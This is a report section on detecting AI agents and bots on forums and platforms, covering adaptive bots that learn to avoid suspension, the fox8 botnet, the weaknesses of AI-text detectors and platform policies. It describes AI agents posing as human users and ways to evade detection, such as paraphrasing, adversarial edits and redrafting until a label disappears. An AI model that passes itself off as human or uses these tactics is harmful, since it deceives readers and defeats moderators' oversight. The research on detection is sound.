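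The contest slightly favoured the bot, because each new detector had trained only on tweets from the previous round. Real platforms are usually in the same position, since they can't train on a bot's new behaviour before it appears. Retraining still helped, as later detectors did better on average across all versions of the bot.

### Bots that learned to avoid suspension

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and detectors identified adaptive bots, using data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter. Of the 305 accounts, 80 were bots and 225 belonged to people recruited online, only 86 of whom took an active part.

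The bots worked in four campaigns of 20, each promoting a view such as support for a 2% wealth tax. A separate program for each campaign controlled when each bot posted, followed, liked or did nothing. The program learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gaining points when its bots won human followers or shifted the opinions of accounts around them, and losing points when a detector suspended a bot. It had been trained on simulated users beforehand.

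The researchers first tested detectors that had not been trained on these bots, since a platform facing a new campaign would have to rely on such detectors. These included BotBuster, which combines several specialised models, and a random forest of the type the bots had practised against. The researchers also asked language models to classify the accounts after giving them a few examples.

| Method | Trained on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
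|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 (Twitter accounts) | 56% | 60% | 56% |
| BotBuster | Cresci and colleagues' 2017 data | 54% | 43% | 52% |
| Random forest | TwiBot-20 | 49% | 65% | 47% |
| Random forest | Cresci and colleagues' 2017 data | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Random forest | Twitter data from 2011 | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | A few examples only | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Pooled human reports | None | 67% | 51% | 65% |

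On the 2017 Twitter accounts, BotBuster had been 97% accurate. Against the new bots, the same version got 52% right.

The reported precision figures appear inflated because the tests seem to have left out many of the human accounts. The random forest trained on 2011 data classified every account as a bot. If the test had covered all 305 accounts, 80 of them bots, its precision would have been 26%, but La Gatta and colleagues report 51%. That figure fits a test on about 156 accounts, including all 80 bots. The figures for human accounts instead fit a test on 166, which would be the 80 bots and the 86 active recruits. A precision of about 50% in this table is therefore no better than chance. If all 225 human accounts were included and the error rates stayed the same, BotBuster's best precision would fall from 56% to about 30%.

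The experiment can't show how much of the detectors' poor performance came from adaptation, because it had no ordinary bots for comparison and DartPost differs from Twitter in many ways. Hays and colleagues found that classifiers dropped almost to chance just from being tested on a different collection of Twitter accounts. Two versions of the random forest did worse than chance, which is the strongest hint of adaptation because the bots had practised against that type of detector.

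### Retraining on the new bots

The researchers then retrained the detectors on four-fifths of the experiment's accounts and tested them on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every account. The random forest's F1 score rose to 0.72 and Llama's to 0.75, while BotBuster reached only 0.61. These scores are modest, since a detector that flagged every account in this sample would score 0.68. The improvement is clearer in accuracy, which was 47% for the random forest trained on TwiBot-20 and 72% for the retrained one.

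The retrained detectors were tested on bots from the same four campaigns they had just been retrained on, and those bots had no chance to adapt to the retraining. A platform could get the benefit of retraining only after identifying enough of a campaign's bots to train on, and it might lose that benefit once the operator noticed.

### What people noticed

At the end of each day, participants could report accounts they thought were bots, and accurate reports earned a bonus. They never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. Repeated reports were more reliable than single ones. Bots made up 47% of accounts with one report, 63% of those with two, and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four.

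Treating every reported account as a bot gave a precision of 58% and a recall of 53%. The pooled result in the table, which had a precision of 67%, gave more weight to people who had been right more often. But the researchers calculated those weights from the true answers, so a forum could weight reports this way only if its moderators had checked enough of each member's earlier reports.

People did not get measurably better at detecting bots over the five days. Nobody told them whether their reports were correct, so they had little to learn from. Native English speakers did much better than other participants, with an F1 score of 0.52 against 0.15. Participants with a master's degree did far worse than the 14 without one, which probably has more to do with an unusual sample of online workers than with the degree itself.

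Combining people and retrained models worked best. One combination reached 87% precision and 68% recall, while the best combination of models alone reached 83% precision with the same recall. On 166 accounts, this means that human reports saved about three people from a false accusation and caught no additional bots. (La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1 score, 0.80, for a different combination, but it can't be right because its precision and recall were both below 0.75.)

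Human reports may be more useful as training material. For detectors first trained on TwiBot-20, daily retraining on accounts people had reported raised F1 scores by up to 20%, though it lowered them on some days. Retraining those detectors on their own high-confidence predictions raised the scores by at most 3% and sometimes lowered them.

### The fox8 botnet

The bots on DartPost adapted their behaviour, but a bot can also become harder to detect by using a language model to write. The best-known early case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, discovered it through the operator's carelessness, by searching for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Most of the accounts they checked belonged to people quoting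 ChatGPT, but some kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and those links led to the rest of the network.

Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 bots. OpenAI's own text classifier did better in a balanced test, with an F1 score of 0.84 when the researchers chose the best threshold for that test. But at the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious when the researchers inspected them. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and text as short as "Thank you" or "amen" scored above the threshold.

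The bots looked much less human as a group. They followed one another in a dense cluster, posted similar mixtures of tweets and replies, and were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as a comparison group of accounts that had mentioned AI language models. Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination could reveal such bots, but they didn't test a coordination detector on them. They had also used shared links to find the network, so its members were expected to have links in common.

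### A detector with 98% accuracy

TRACE-Bot, a detector built by Wang and colleagues, seems to have solved the problem. It combines profile details, activity patterns and the output of two AI-text detectors. It was 98.5% accurate on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a set of 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 genuine users.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers made the test data. They randomly split each set of accounts, using 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. TRACE-Bot was therefore trained on hundreds of fox8 bots and then tested on others from the same operator. The human accounts in the fox8 set came from older research collections, with tweets gathered years before ChatGPT existed. A detector could do well on this set partly by distinguishing older tweets from newer ones.

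The text and activity data also added almost nothing. Profile information alone gave the same accuracy as the full model on fox8 and slightly higher accuracy on BotSim-24, at 99%. Tweet data alone gave about 80% on both. Wang and colleagues call TRACE-Bot robust, but their robustness tests changed only the amount of training data and the proportion of bots in it, and didn't include bots that tried to evade detection.

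Language-model detectors can be fragile too. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports that adversarial changes cut accuracy by up to 48% in tests. An ensemble of models stayed 86% accurate and wrongly flagged about 13% of human accounts.

### Whether people can recognise a model

People are poor at recognising current models in written conversation. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of games when it was told to play a persona. In an earlier test, judges took GPT-4 for a human in at most 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. The results varied a lot with the instructions, which on a forum come from the operator. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and newer models are probably at least as convincing.

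Less widely spoken languages don't seem to offer much protection against undetected bots. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time and wrong 44%, with the rest undecided. With so few games, the true success rate could be about 30% to 65%, but nothing suggests that the judges had a reliable method.

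People are better at telling humans from machines when they can hear the other party, but that is little help on a text forum. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, participants were right 73% of the time overall and recognised 84% of the conversations that involved a machine.

Judges in these experiments know they may be talking to a machine. Most forum readers have no such warning, and nobody on r/ChangeMyView said they suspected the Zurich accounts. Experienced readers can do better when they know what ordinary contributions look like. Wikipedia's volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist within days, though nobody knows how many other agents they have missed.

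### AI-text detectors on forum posts

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. The best commercial detectors are very accurate on unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI-generated ones, a quarter of them Reddit posts, and both classified every text correctly.

A detector that flags none of 200 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. If 1% of a forum's posts were AI-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag three human posts for every two AI posts it caught. The 200 human texts also came from a public benchmark, which may be easier for detectors than a forum's own posts.

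Free detectors are less dependable. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) calibrated two of them for Reddit comments. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect comments by only one of the models tested, GPT-4o, while Binoculars could detect those by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An operator who used a different model might avoid detection by both without trying to.

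Short posts are even harder to detect when the model that wrote them was trained on social media writing. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), no ready-made detector exceeded 61% accuracy on such posts, and GPTZero did no better than guessing. That test did not include Pangram. The Pangram tests cited in this report used articles, longer posts and academic passages, so its accuracy on a two-sentence comment is unclear.

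Paraphrasing also weakens detection. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) measured GPTZero's recall on DeepSeek's text at 94% for the original, 82% after ordinary paraphrasing and 52% after a rewrite meant to sound human. That study had only 49 samples, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found a similar problem after running thousands of academic passages, averaging 180 words, through a commercial rewriting tool. Pangram's average score for the recent passages was then close to zero, which is how it scores human writing.

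The two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, sometimes give different results even on text that nobody has tried to disguise. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of the 1,000, and 108 of those were articles that it labelled as human and Pangram as AI-generated. In each case at least one detector was wrong, unless the article mixed human and AI writing.

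Text that mixes human and AI writing is a serious problem for communities that allow AI editing but not AI drafting. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors including Pangram and GPTZero and concluded that such policies cannot currently be enforced. A forum that let people correct their English with AI but banned generated comments would face the same difficulty.

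Some groups may also be falsely accused more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an OpenAI detector from the time of GPT-2 on almost 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The difference is small, and newer detectors might show a larger gap or none.

Even a perfect text detector would not show which accounts are agents, because people post AI-written text too. A high detection score is at most a reason to look at an account more closely.

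### How well coordination survives

Rewriting posts doesn't hide that many accounts are making the same argument. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how much this helps detection. It added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, so it was known which channels were fake. Each detector ranked the channels by how closely they resembled one another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

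| What the detector compared | AUC when the campaign showed the pattern | AUC when the pattern was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

Only the comparison of meanings worked across different styles of campaign, including those split between English and Russian. This method found every campaign whose channels pushed the message four times a day. When each channel pushed a vague message once a day, the AUC still looked respectable, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

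Catching 80% of the hardest campaign, or eight fake channels, meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the genuine channels, or roughly 32. The error rate was much higher for some political groups than others, at 30% for "alternative geopolitics" channels and 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same sources naturally resemble each other.

This signal could weaken as more people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaigns'. The ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, and the campaigns no longer stood out. The result is worrying, although the simulation exaggerates the problem because real people who use AI won't all sound as alike as agents running on a single model.

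Operators may find it hard to keep their agents from coordinating. In the simulations in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents that simply knew which others shared their goal coordinated almost as much as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy.

### Account history and what platforms can see

Bot operators can rewrite a post in seconds, but they can't change when an account was opened. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared a detector based on account data, such as age and follower counts, with one based on text. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, the account detector had an AUC of 0.98 and the text detector had 0.83. Making the bots' tweets look more human lowered the text detector's AUC but didn't affect the account detector.

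That last result was inevitable because the account detector never looked at the tweets. The test also didn't include bots that had adapted their accounts. Its human examples were unusual, since almost half had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Account age can also mislead. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old when Yang and Menczer found them, perhaps because the operator had bought or stolen them.

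Bots can imitate networks of followers, though less easily than text. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that detectors based on these networks became much less accurate when simulated bots learned to form human-like connections.

These signals stay more reliable than text as bots adapt, because faking them takes time, money or many accounts. Platforms also have records that outsiders can't see, such as which accounts log in from the same device or network address. These records may have helped Reddit catch many of the Zurich accounts, but outsiders can't check how well such records work against bots that adapt.

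Small forums have much less evidence for detecting bots. An agent such as "Claire", in the gardening forum, posts alone, and its account ages like any other. The forum's volunteers see one email address, one network address and sensible advice about tomato blight.

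## What do forums and platforms do now, and does it work?

Large platforms increasingly want automated or AI-generated accounts to be labeled, and they restrict unlabeled ones they catch. Wikipedia makes bot operators apply for permission, many open-source projects want a person to take responsibility for each contribution, and the EA Forum, a discussion site, runs posts through an AI-text detector. Little evidence exists on how well these measures work against operators who want to hide their agents. None of these sites appears to have published an estimate of how many agents it misses.

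### Reddit's label and human checks

Reddit announced its current approach on 25 March 2026, in a post by Steve Huffman headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Automated accounts that follow the site's rules get the [App] label. Help Net Security describes two versions of the label, one for software built with Reddit's own developer tools and one for other automated accounts that have registered or that Reddit has identified. Reddit used to label what apps posted, but it now labels the account, so the label covers everything the account does.

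Registration also gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, although the label doesn't tell readers who that is. Shambaugh had no such contact details when MJ Rathbun attacked him. To encourage registration, Reddit said developers who signed up by the end of June might qualify for a payment for moving their apps to its platform.

The label doesn't distinguish an agent from a simple script. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, even a human moderator who types every comment but uses a script for routine chores could be labelled as an app. Huffman acknowledged the problem, and Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for their automation.

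Reddit may require unlabelled accounts that seem automated to show that a person runs them. Posting speed is one trigger, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Huffman's post also mentions "web agents", which use the site through a browser as a person would. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks began with passkeys and Face ID, and that accounts that fail may face restrictions. Huffman said the checks would be rare.

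Passing a check shows that a person is available, but not that the person writes the posts. An operator could touch a fingerprint sensor and then leave an agent running unattended. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed because each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right for passkeys, which Reddit admits give "no proof of individuality". But a check that limited each person to one account would have made 34 accounts much harder to run.

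The Zurich accounts might never have posted fast enough to trigger a check. They made 1,783 comments over about four months, or roughly one comment per account every two or three days.

Because Reddit as a whole allows AI-written text, communities that ban it, such as r/ChangeMyView, have to enforce the rule themselves.

### Why removal counts don't show what Reddit misses

Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. PPC Land first presented this as a sign of a growing problem, then corrected its article to say that removals had been at that level for a long time.

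The number of accounts Reddit removes doesn't show how good it is at finding bots. Removing 100,000 bot accounts a day would catch 91% of them if operators created 110,000 a day, but only 10% if they created a million. A rise in removals could mean better detection or more bots. Removed accounts are also cheap to replace. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents each in November 2026, so replacing a day's removals would cost around $9,300.

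Newer figures have similar limits. In June 2026, Huffman wrote that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million views of spam a day and revoking nearly 2 million fake votes, according to a later article by PPC Land (2026). In July, Reddit said that its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Blocked views never happened, so Reddit must have estimated how many views the spam would have received. If the June and July figures describe the same spam, the estimate is about 920 views per post or comment.

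Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. This figure is more relevant to readers because it measures the spam that got through. But it can include only spam that someone has recognised, so it would normally miss an agent that passes for a human user.

Calculating the recall of Reddit's filters requires a list of accounts they should have caught, compiled independently of the filters. The Zurich researchers supplied one, and Reddit had removed 21 of their 34 accounts. (Novaknown wrongly says that nobody caught them.) Reddit produced another list in 2018, when it investigated accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post under false names. Routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, Reddit's score for popular posts.

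Reddit caught 62% of the accounts in one case and 51% in the other. Neither rate is a good estimate for today's agents. The Russian accounts are old and had people behind them, the Zurich sample is tiny, and the 2018 investigation's total excludes any accounts it missed. Both rates are still more informative than the daily removals. A platform could get a better figure by running its own test agents and counting how many its filters caught, or by closely examining a random sample of accounts.

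Much of the new spam on Reddit is hard to recognise because of its commercial purpose. Brands plant favourable posts in the hope that chatbots such as ChatGPT will repeat them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story. One seller that Novaknown found charges 20 cents for a custom comment from an established account and 2 cents for an upvote. Reddit now uses language models to look for such coordinated hype, but Bloomberg notes that the site still relies heavily on users to remove posts that break the rules.

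Those users have sometimes had less evidence to work with. In 2025, moderators reported that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their accounts' posting histories. Reddit's own filters still have access to hidden histories. One moderator suggested limiting the setting to accounts at least a year old, which would make bot farms more expensive to run.

### Digg's closure

Digg, a link-sharing site, relaunched as a rival to Reddit and closed in March 2026 after failing to contain a bot infestation, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried both its own tools and outside vendors, but that this was not enough. Members' votes decided what appeared on the site, so fake votes affected every reader. Mezzell also blamed the closure on the difficulty of drawing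 people away from communities they already belonged to.

That second reason makes it hard to say how much bots contributed. A struggling company might prefer to blame them, and Digg didn't publish data outsiders could check. But a new site is more vulnerable to bots than an old one because it has fewer human users. Reddit has more than 120 million daily users, so 100,000 undetected bots would equal less than 0.1% of that number. On a site with 50,000 human members, the same bots would make up two-thirds of all accounts.

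### Instagram, Facebook and X

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, labels both content and accounts. A photographer who posts one realistic AI image needs a content label, which marks a single picture, video or recording. An advertising agency that runs an invented fashion model needs an account label, which covers the whole profile, including posts that would not need a label by themselves.

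Instagram introduced its "AI creator" label in May 2026 as a voluntary tag that had no effect on how widely the site recommended an account. Before Instagram changed the rule, reporters found many AI personas passing as human. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* cites a New York Times investigation that found hundreds of them promoting health supplements, and a Wired investigation into invented men advertising a gay dating app. Nobody counted how many accounts adopted the label, but it plainly failed with some of those that had the most to gain from hiding that they were AI.

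On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and added a penalty for omitting it. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that profiles featuring an AI-generated person without the label are no longer recommended to new audiences, while labelled profiles still are. This considerably changes the incentive for influencers who depend on recommendations to find followers, because omitting the label may now reduce their reach, while the algorithm still doesn't penalise using it.

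Facebook and Instagram extended the penalty to individual posts on 2 December. Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio now need a label, and the platforms will stop recommending accounts altogether if they repeatedly leave it off (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Facebook also renamed its account label "AI-generated Page". Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person will lose reach if they don't use it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

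These rules mostly miss agents that join discussions, because they depend on what an account shows rather than on who or what controls it. An account that features an AI-generated person needs the label even if a human chooses every picture and writes every caption. An agent that comments in a Facebook hiking group under an ordinary name, with a photograph of a mountain, doesn't appear to need the label, because it features no AI-generated person and the content rule doesn't cover text. Even if the rule did apply, losing recommendations would have little effect on an agent that reaches readers by replying to them.

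The December rule is days old, so there are no results yet. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it effectively, given how much unlabelled AI material is already on its sites, including fake veterans and faith healers. Meta admits that its detection makes mistakes and misses content, according to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026). The detection relies partly on signals that editing software leaves in a file. Meta explains that an image may carry such a signal even if a tool used AI only to change its size or colour, although the new rule exempts minor edits. Instagram also plans to mark photographs taken with its own camera, which would let some photographers prove that their work is human.

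X is testing labels on posts instead of accounts. Its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples at a conference in New York in November 2026. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tags would describe how a post used AI and why the system flagged it, so that its author could dispute specific points. X hopes to train the system on these disputes, which should help it learn which human posts it flags by mistake. They will teach it little about the AI posts it misses, because unlabeled posts produce no disputes.

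### Permission to run a bot on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has required permission for bots since long before language models existed. To apply, an operator describes the task, the software and how often the bot will edit. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial, check the edits, and then approve the bot for that task only. The bot gets its own account, which is marked as a bot and linked to its operator's account. Administrators can block it if it malfunctions.

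This tells other editors that the account is a bot, what it is supposed to do and whom to complain to, which is nearly everything they could want from disclosure. The operator can remain pseudonymous as long as other editors can reach them through their username. Wikipedia has held operators accountable this way for years, even though few people know their legal names, which weakens the claim that accountability requires real names.

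The approval process depends on operators applying. TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind began editing without approval, so volunteers had to notice them and then spend time deciding what to do.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors also adopted a stricter guideline on text, which bars the use of language models to generate content for new or existing articles. The old rule covered only new articles written from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, warned that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site far more than a human editor could.

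Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. This exception is sensible for people who need help with English, but it is hard to enforce because detectors can't reliably tell whether a model polished a text or drafted it. Some editors wanted a stricter rule. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, likes the rule's spirit but also thinks it isn't strict enough.

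### Who answers for a contribution to open-source software

Open-source projects disagree about AI code more than Wikipedians do about AI prose. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned contributions made with AI tools since 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. LLVM accepts them if a person has reviewed the work and labels any substantial AI content. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also accepts AI-assisted code and asks contributors to name the tool, but only a person can certify that the code may legally be submitted.

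Suppose an agent finds a correct fix for a crash. Gentoo would refuse it however good it was. LLVM and the Linux kernel could accept it, but only after a person had read it and signed off on it. People can sign off on code they haven't understood, which Matplotlib tries to prevent by asking for a human who can show that they understand the change.

GitHub hosts many of these projects. Its terms don't let bots register accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account" if they provide a valid email address and accept responsibility for what the account does. This helps GitHub more than it helps maintainers such as Shambaugh, who don't get the address.

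GitHub mainly gives maintainers ways to shut people out. They can block an account, or temporarily limit comments and proposed changes to people who have contributed before. Since February 2026, they have also been able to turn off outside proposals entirely or accept proposals only from chosen collaborators. These controls save time because maintainers don't have to work out whether a stranger is an agent, but they also exclude human beginners. No project seems to have measured how much reviewing time it saved, or how many newcomers it lost, because of its AI policy.

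### Scanning posts on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, has tried both self-disclosure and detection. It first asked authors to state at the top of a post when a language model had written much of it. The EA Forum (2026) dropped this requirement on 3 July 2026 because it had failed. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, wrote disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it.

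The design seems to have caused some of the over-disclosure. One member thought the default warning box was scaring people into declaring every use of AI, and disliked having to read a disclaimer before each essay. A moderator replied that disclosure was for readers, who might otherwise read half a post before finding out what it was. The moderator also admitted that the rule was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome. That burden probably fell mostly on honest authors, since the others could write a misleading note.

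The forum now scans every new post with Pangram and either labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators use broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and have set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing will go unlabelled. They had been using Pangram privately to settle disputes and found it "remarkably accurate". That experience is useful, but it can't establish an error rate because they rarely knew for certain who had written a post.

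Scanning has a clear advantage over self-disclosure because an author can't avoid it by lying. But the forum lets authors see the label while a post is still a draft. This is fair to people who fear a false label, but it also lets anyone trying to evade detection rewrite a paragraph, save the draft and repeat until the label disappears.

The labels also cover only posts. The forum doesn't scan comments, where an agent would write most of its text, and only asks people to disclose AI use there. Moderators review each new member's first post or comment, then promote it, leave it on a less visible page or ban the account. This review probably keeps out more crude agents than the detector does.

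LessWrong, a neighbouring site, requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections, but still relies on them to do so. If they are honest, this tells readers more than a single label for the whole post would.

### Who does the work

| Method | Who does most of the work | What a wrongly flagged person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's checks | Reddit, helped by members' reports | Show that a person is there |
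| Meta's limits on reach | Meta | Accept the label or request a review |
| Wikipedia's bot approval | Operators who apply, and volunteers | Ask an administrator to lift a block |
| Open-source review | Contributors and maintainers | Explain the work to the maintainers |
| EA Forum's scans | Software, with moderators handling disputes | Email the moderators or report their own post |

Reddit and Meta can spread the cost of detection over millions of accounts. Wikipedia and open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have to examine whatever operators send. Requiring operators to get approval shifts some of that work to those who follow the rules, since they must explain a bot before running it. When an operator ignores the rules, volunteers still have to find the agent and clean up after it.

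User reports also shift work onto members. Reddit wants to make reporting easier and to treat members' comments about suspected bots as evidence. In the DartPost experiment, several independent reports were a much better guide than one. But Reddit users could organise reports against someone whose views they dislike, and that person would then have to pass a check to keep taking part. PPC Land notes that Huffman's announcement included no specific safeguards against this.

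### Appealing against a wrong label

Reddit's users worried less about the [App] label than about an automated system misclassifying them as bots. One said she lost an Instagram account after it was wrongly flagged as automated. She sent in videos of herself, but the account wasn't restored and she found no person to appeal to. This is one unverified story, and Instagram's rules for AI profiles now include an appeal, but it illustrates what can go wrong when the same kind of system that made a mistake also reviews the evidence.

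Meta's new process has a different flaw in that it may encourage false declarations. If Meta mistakes a real photograph for an AI-generated one and reduces its reach, the person who posted it can request a review, or can regain eligibility by declaring that it was AI-generated. A creator who earns money from a post in its first few hours may find the false declaration quicker. Readers would then see a false AI label on a real photograph, and Meta would record its mistaken detection as correct.

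Successful appeals are a poor measure of a detector's mistakes, because some people won't notice that their reach has fallen and others won't think one post is worth an argument. The EA Forum's process is less likely to hide errors this way, because authors can see the label before they publish and can write to a moderator. But it is hard to know what evidence a wrongly accused writer should send. Earlier drafts would help if the writer kept them, although a model can produce convincing drafts too.

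### What a small forum can afford

Suppose two volunteers run a gardening forum that gets 2,000 posts a month, including first posts from 60 new members. Reading those first posts before they appear would take two hours a month at two minutes each. Reading every post in advance would take 33 hours even at one minute each, which is too much for most volunteers. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human posts would flag up to 20 of them a month. Settling each dispute might take 15 minutes, or five hours in all, not counting the time spent on real AI posts.

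Of these measures, reviewing first posts therefore gives the most benefit for the effort, though mainly against spam. An agent like "Claire" would pass easily, and so would a bought account whose first post is years old. Asking every member to prove they are human would deter some of the people the forum wants. Several Reddit users threatened to leave over mandatory ID.

A small forum could also borrow the simplest part of Wikipedia's process. Before running an agent, an operator would write to the moderators to explain its purpose and give a working contact address, and would put "bot" in the agent's name. A forum that gets only a few such requests a year can handle them by email.

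## Can accounts prove what they are instead of being detected?

A forum could ask accounts to prove what they are instead of searching for hidden agents. Humans would show that they had enrolled somewhere as a unique person, and agents would show which company or operator runs them. This could stop one person from opening a thousand accounts and would make cooperative operators easier to find, but it can't show that a human wrote a particular post.

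### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account holder is a unique human, without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace where the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

Suppose a gardener called Ana wants to join a forum that asks for one:

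1. **Enrolment.** Ana convinces an issuer that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled with it before. The issuer could be a government that checks her tax number or a company that scans her eyes.
2. **Issue.** The issuer signs a credential, and Ana's phone stores it with a secret number that the issuer never sees.
3. **Proof.** The forum asks for evidence. Ana's phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
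4. **Pseudonym.** The phone also sends a pseudonym that works only on that forum.

In a common design, the pseudonym is H(s, f), where s is Ana's secret number, f is the forum's name and H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also confirms that s belongs to a valid credential. If Ana tries to register again, she gets the same pseudonym because s and f haven't changed, so the forum can refuse the second account. On a hiking forum, f is different, so she gets a different pseudonym, and the two forums can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a member.

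Instead of one account, a forum could allow each person three verified accounts that other members can't link to each other. If moderators ban someone, they can also refuse that person's pseudonym in future, so the person can't return just by choosing a new username.

Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could not pass for a person offline or break advanced cryptography, and the design relies on both assumptions. They also prefer several issuers to one, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person online. But someone who enrols with four issuers can open four accounts on a forum that accepts them all.

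### What passkeys and World ID prove

Reddit asks suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them, and accepts passkeys, Face ID, World ID or, in some countries, government ID, according to the TechCrunch report on Slashdot. Steve Huffman said the aim is to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is". These methods differ in whether they can also show that each account is run by a different person.

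A passkey replaces a password with a pair of keys created by the user's device, which keeps the secret key and gives the public one to the website. At each login the website sends a random number, and the device signs it, usually after the user touches a sensor or looks at the camera. The signature shows that somebody with access to the device made a gesture, but not that this person is different from the owner of any other account, because one phone can hold passkeys for many accounts on the same site. Some passkeys exist only in software, so an operator may be able to automate even the gesture unless the site accepts only approved devices. Adler and colleagues point out that even special-purpose hardware keys don't establish that their holders are distinct people, because the keys are too easy to collect.

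World ID is closer to a personhood credential. It comes from Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are a unique human, and the person then receives a World ID. But the World ID app manages three types of proof, and only "Proof of Human" requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each company using World ID decides which level to require, so a "verified with World ID" badge could mean different things on different sites.

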